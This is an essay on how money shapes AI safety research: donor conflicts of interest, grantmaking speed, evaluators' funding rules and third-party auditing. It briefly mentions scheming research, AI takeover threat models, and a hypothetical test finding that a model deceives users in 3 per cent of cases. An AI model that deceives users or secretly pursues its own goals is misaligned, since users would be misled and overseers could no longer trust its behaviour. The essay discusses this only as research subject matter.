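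When someone posted the study's abstract on LessWrong, the few replies dealt with its wording and layout. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, gives a better answer to the study's main claim. Many of the experts held the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and found the field split on many important questions. This counts against the idea that the community thinks alike, though people can disagree about conclusions and still share methods and blind spots.

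### What insularity cost and what it protected

In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer in December 2025, the journalist Celia Ford argued that funders and researchers who live, work and socialise together can mistake groupthink for truth. For example, specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing known methods because they ignored mainstream conferences. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, thought the researchers might read too much into their results, as ape-language researchers did 50 years ago.

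Insularity also protected the field. Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Reviewers with that attitude would probably have rejected the early work, whereas people on the forums took the problem seriously and criticised the work in detail. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, because overworked, unpaid reviewers increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT.

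Money did not create these habits, since the field developed many of them when it had hardly any funding. It may have helped them survive, because a researcher whose grantmaker reads the forums does not need a journal's approval to keep a job. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, partly blames grantmakers for the popularity of interpretability, but they have paid for very little of it. Ford's outlet gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, which was therefore funding criticism of the field.

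Another problem is political. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field had raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's anger into politics. The article was published in April 2026, after a violent attack that safety campaigners condemned.

Philanthropists can also pay for better checking. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announces a planned journal for alignment research that will pay reviewers and have one of them write a public guide to each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. MacKinlay and Riedel, the journal's managing editors, think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable. At that price, reviewing all 657 interpretability papers from 2025 would cost about $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to give this year. Finding enough qualified reviewers with time to do it would be much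 harder than finding the money.

*An Alignment Journal* reports that a reviewing trial at a small conference cost about $850 a paper. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards. The journal's editors expect their philanthropic funders to influence how it develops. At first, they do not plan to publish replications, the kind of check Navaie found missing.

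### The spring of 2022

The FTX Future Fund's arrival in 2022 tested whether a community that valued frank criticism would keep it up when money became easy to get. The evidence covers effective altruism as a whole, which supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people.

In April 2022 a writer under the name CitizenTen warned of applicants who faked belief, and quoted one boast, "all I had to do was pretend to care about x". CitizenTen had also heard of chat groups devoted to gaming grant applications, and cited a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions as the kind of prize that invites cheating. These are second-hand remarks without names or numbers. No one seems to have counted faked applications, or compared what 2022 grant winners went on to do with what earlier winners did.

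*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post from late 2025, lists another six popular posts about the new money from March to May 2022. George Rosenfield feared that free spending would harm the movement's image and its reasoning, while Ben Kuhn thought grift was the bigger risk. The seven posts are better evidence than later recollections because people wrote them while the fund was still making grants. They show that the money did not stop people from complaining about spending. None of the titles questions where the money came from, though few people outside FTX could have known about the fraud.

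Reluctance to offend the donor himself is harder to document. In the comments on the 2025 post, one person who had talked to Bankman-Fried recalled not wanting to insult him even after the collapse, in case he became powerful again. "Sometimes that made me too cautious", they wrote. This account is first-hand, but it comes from one person, three years after the collapse. The discussion thread *Possible Anthropic billionaires* mentions a "general vibe" that the community had been unprepared for FTX's money and that its culture had suffered.

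According to the 2025 post, the collapse cut the discussion short. The post cites the blogger Ozy, who was still criticising showy spending in early 2024. If so, the end of the boom did not restore the old habits, unlike in Stanford's exams. Another commenter replied that such discussions were too anxious and did not make anyone less corruptible.

### Ten million dollars in 12 days

Funders are now giving far more than they did in 2022, and faster. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and removed approval steps, especially for grants it considers clearly good enough, so two people now decide a typical grant. It took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

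There is a good case for deciding grants quickly. Late research may be useless if the funder is right about how soon AI will transform the world. Quick decisions also spare applicants months of waiting and let each grantmaker handle more grants. Slower methods have not clearly done better. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own evaluators complained about this year's slow main round.

Two people may share a mistake that a third would have caught. Whether another month of checking is worthwhile depends on how quickly delay reduces the good a grant does. Suppose a grant does a fifth less good for each year of delay. A month's delay then loses just under 2 per cent of its value, so the extra checking is worthwhile if it stops one worthless grant in every 54 of the same size. If delay halves a grant's value each year, it must stop one in 18. In practice it must stop more than this, because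 checking also takes staff time that could go to other grants.

Fast decisions also favour people grantmakers already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his own team, told Ford that with someone he knew it was "just so much easier". Speed does not always favour insiders, since Tsimerman came from outside the field. But he had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and an unknown applicant with an equally good plan would probably have waited longer. The medal is also weak evidence that he can run an institute.

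Coefficient Giving could find out what it loses by approving grants quickly if it sent a random sample to a third reviewer before approval and recorded how often the decision changed. Two years later, it could compare the results of grants that had the extra review with those that didn't.

### Measuring a change in norms

Forum archives could show whether grants make people less willing to criticise their funders. A researcher could count how often grant winners publicly criticised a funder before and after receiving its money, and compare the change with that among applicants the funder turned down. A drop among the winners alone would suggest reluctance, although some might have come to like the funder.

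Navaie could learn more about the effect of money by also scoring papers from before 2022 and ordinary machine-learning papers from the same years. He could then check whether anyone outside the original team repeated each paper's work within two years.

Kaiser's method would suit the fellowships, whose project lists could show what share of trainees work on conceptual questions and what share run experiments on current models. The comparison should be between programmes in the same year, some with two trainees per mentor and others with eight. Comparing different years would be misleading, because better models made experiments more practical just as the money arrived. If the crowded programmes had a much smaller share of conceptual projects, AI safety would be repeating what happened in physics.

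## Can AI safety researchers be believed when AI wealth pays them?

In its first decade, AI safety got most of its funding from a fortune made at Facebook. The next large donors will probably be Anthropic's founders and employees, and the founders' pledged shares alone were worth more than $100 billion when the company listed. Some of the nonprofits they are likely to support test Anthropic's models or judge its safety claims. An evaluator that depended on these gifts could lose money by publishing a damaging finding, because the donors' shares might fall and the donors might resent it.

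Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, as Transformer reported. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out on LessWrong that many employees move in AI safety circles and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares might therefore satisfy the rule while depending on donations from people who hold them.

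Karnofsky's ties show how close the two sides are. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists him among that organisation's leaders, beside Moskovitz and Tuna. These ties are public, and he raised the donation problem publicly himself.

### How honest people can produce a biased field

Money can bias a field even when nobody in it lies, because it affects which groups survive. Suppose there are 20 honest evaluation groups, and ten of them tend to give companies the benefit of the doubt. Each year donors renew the grants of 90 per cent of these lenient groups and 70 per cent of the strict ones. After five years about six lenient groups and two strict ones are left. The strict groups' share has fallen from half to 22 per cent, though no group has changed its opinions.

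Money also affects which questions people ask. A group may be free to publish any result but find funding only to test whether a new model is safe to release, not to ask whether the company should have trained it. The US Navy had little reason to pay anyone to study whales, though it never told oceanographers what to conclude about them.

Finally, money can affect the conclusions people state. Two groups might run the same test and find that a model deceives its users in 3 per cent of cases, but one might call this an early warning and the other might call it rare behaviour that better training should fix. A promise of editorial independence helps grantees describe their results freely, but it doesn't help a group that never got a grant.

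### What drug trials show

Nobody has measured any of these effects in AI safety. Medicine has the best figures, because thousands of similar trials declare who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Favourable efficacy results were 27 per cent more common in the sponsored studies (risk ratio 1.27).

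| | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Patients and doctors properly kept unaware of the treatment | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If half of independent trials came out in a product's favour, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, so a careful reader of the methods could have missed the bias. As the third row shows, sponsored studies more often worded their conclusions in ways that their own results did not support.

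Part of the gap may be innocent. Companies drop many drugs that look weak, so the ones that reach a large trial may be more likely to work. But *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) gives a less comforting explanation. About 70 to 75 per cent of drug companies' spending on trials goes to contract firms rather than independent researchers. The companies and their contractors usually design the trial, analyse the data and draft the article. They can pick a weak rival drug for comparison, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

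Donors to METR do not design its tests or write its reports, so the figures from drug trials probably overstate the effect of donations. The figures are a better guide to what frontier AI companies publish about their own models, because the companies' staff choose the tests, run them and describe the results.

Mixed funding may reduce the bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. Highly cited trials are an unusual sample, and trials with several funders may differ in other ways.

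### Will Anthropic's shareholders pay its critics?

Critics expect the new donors to avoid funding groups that would restrain their company, such as PauseAI and MIRI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Defenders reply that many of the donors cared about AI safety before they had money. Ben Mann, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, wrote a blog post in 2019 explaining why he now considered himself an effective altruist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly pledged to give at least a tenth of his income to effective charities.

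The defenders are probably right that the donors are sincere, but sincere donors can still narrow a field. People who thought building the most capable AI models was reckless would mostly not have joined a company that builds them, so the donors' early beliefs included the view that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier. Wealth did not cause that belief, but people who share it will now have more money.

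There are few grants to test either view against, because most Anthropic staff cannot yet sell their shares. Their political donations offer a hint. By March, employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety rules, including Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York. We would not expect that if the simplest version of the critics' charge were true. However, a group to which Anthropic had given $20 million was also backing Bores, so the donations show employees agreeing with their employer, not restraining it.

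Jaan Tallinn is a better counterexample. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, yet according to Manifund, his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund go beyond speed limits to liability laws and committees with the power to veto projects. Lightcone Commons, which he and Moskovitz fund, takes advice from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop development of superhuman AI. So some AI wealth pays people who would restrain the companies. But Tallinn worried about AI for years before he invested and does not work for Anthropic, so he may not be representative of its employees.

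Elmore's charge is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving has a reason to keep Anthropic's staff happy, since it is looking for new donors and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. But a foundation might also refuse to fund a protest group because it dislikes protest or doubts that a halt is achievable. Coefficient Giving's grant list can't show which explanation is right, because it does not record refusals or the reasons for them.

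A fairer test will be possible soon, when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. Somebody could then check whether donors with shares in AI companies choose different applications from Lightcone Commons' shared list than its other donors do. If the shareholders gave much less to groups that want binding limits on the companies, the critics would have a strong case, though some of the difference could reflect opinions the shareholders held before they were rich.

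### Who refuses what

Organisations in the field have adopted very different rules about company money.

| | Money from AI companies | Money from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refused, apart from free use of models | Refused |
| Astralis Foundation | Refused | Refused |
| Apollo Research | Fees for tests, but no other grants from companies it tests | No published rule |
| Epoch AI | Accepted for contracts | No published rule |
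| UK Alignment Project | Accepted, alongside other donors | Not applicable |

METR has tightened its rules as the sums have grown. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR would take gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and these gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026 it was also refusing gifts from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. METR now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule removes the dependence that Karnofsky described.

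The rule does not remove every tie, since it covers employees but not investors. The supporters METR thanks include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was built with Tallinn's money. METR also uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it studies. A company that disliked a report could withdraw its models, which might hurt METR more than losing a donor. METR responds by disclosing in each assessment any conflict it cannot remove.

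Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks companies to pay the market price for its work, as accountants do. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company away from tests of its models. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular answer, but an unhappy client can still hire somebody else next time.

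Epoch AI has worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Its *Funders* says that Epoch seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes and charges at least what industry consultants charge, so that donors do not subsidise companies. Epoch also promises to disclose sponsorship. In January 2025, mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, complained that they had not known that OpenAI was paying for it and had access to most of the problems. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and it now lists the contract but not the price.

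Epoch's contracts get more attention, but it depends most on Coefficient Giving, which supplied $47.8 million, or 96 per cent, of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch publishes amounts. Epoch also keeps part of its savings in AI and chip stocks because it expects to need more money if AI booms. This hedge is sensible, but it gives an organisation that reports on AI progress a small financial interest in investors' enthusiasm for AI.

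Astralis has the strictest rule of the five. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its funding. Manifund describes the rule without mentioning people who merely own AI shares, and almost all rich investors now own some.

Strict rules also have a drawback for the rest of the field, because Anthropic employees who want to fund outside scrutiny cannot give to METR and will tend to give to groups with looser policies instead. In March, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

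Coefficient Giving has a different problem, because it sometimes invests in private companies working on AI or biosecurity. In October it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give all the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. This is meant to keep them from having a financial stake in companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. The foundation says the investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

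The transfer stops Coefficient Giving from owning the shares, but the funder may still benefit if their value rises. In August Coefficient Giving (2026) gave the same charity $212 million in cash. If the charity's AI shares rose sharply, the funder could cut its cash grants for bed nets and spend the savings elsewhere. It could prevent this by promising that its malaria grants will not depend on the shares' value. The policy also does not cover AI shares that its donors hold.

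The Alignment Project pools more than £27 million for alignment research under the UK AI Security Institute. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as philanthropists. Pooling makes it hard for one company to reward or punish a particular researcher, and research on new methods seldom involves evaluating a company. The funding is more likely to bias the choice of research questions. Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies supply a tenth of the money or most of it.

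### Auditors who choose their clients carefully

On 3 December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The promise carries out part of an accord they signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls it nonbinding. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

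The companies hire the auditors, so they will presumably also pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and she would gain from stricter requirements.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives reason to worry. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The safeguards were strong on paper, since auditors could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their licences for false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29 per cent of audit readings under this system falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Audits were often priced too low to cover the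 cost of taking the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories under the new rules then cut their pollution.

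The experiment tested all the changes together, so nobody can say which mattered most. A similar scheme would be harder to run for AI, because emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, whereas much of an AI audit is judgement. With six companies and few qualified auditors, the auditors and companies would also soon know each other. Still, the companies could pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors, which would cost them no more than hiring their own.

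METR may not fill the gap. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR has never meant to claim that it audits companies or meaningfully oversees them.

### Washington and the public

Political attacks on the field's funding began well before Anthropic's staff could sell their shares. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December it reported that RAND, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics said the network drew officials' attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms and the companies causing them.

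The arrangement dates back to at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began placing scientists in Congress. But its fellows come from every science, while one donor with firm views about AI paid for much of Horizon's programme. The reporting showed who paid, but not whether the fellows' advice differed from what other staff would have given. Finding out would require comparing bills and hearings from offices that took fellows with those from similar offices that did not.

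A later charge is that safety advocacy protects the leading companies from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If he were right, Anthropic should favour rules that burden small rivals most. The main example, California's 2025 AI safety law, is evidence against this. Anthropic endorsed the law, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but almost no start-ups. Other AI investors and executives funded Leading the Future, the committee that campaigns against such rules, so the industry has no common interest in them. The charge would be more plausible for rules that required every developer to get an expensive licence.

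Sacks thinks AI safety money makes the rules too harsh, while PauseAI thinks it makes them too gentle. Both could be partly right about different groups, but because they disagree, the field can't easily satisfy its critics by changing donors. The field's association with effective altruism adds to the problem. The Next Web quotes Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, as saying the name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors, notes his organisation's grants to the movement, including almost $10 million for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours.

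It is unclear how much of this reaches the public. A Pew survey published in April 2025 found that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. People will probably extend some of that distrust to evaluators who seem to work for the companies. But pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people trust AI safety researchers, or whether learning who pays them would change the answer.
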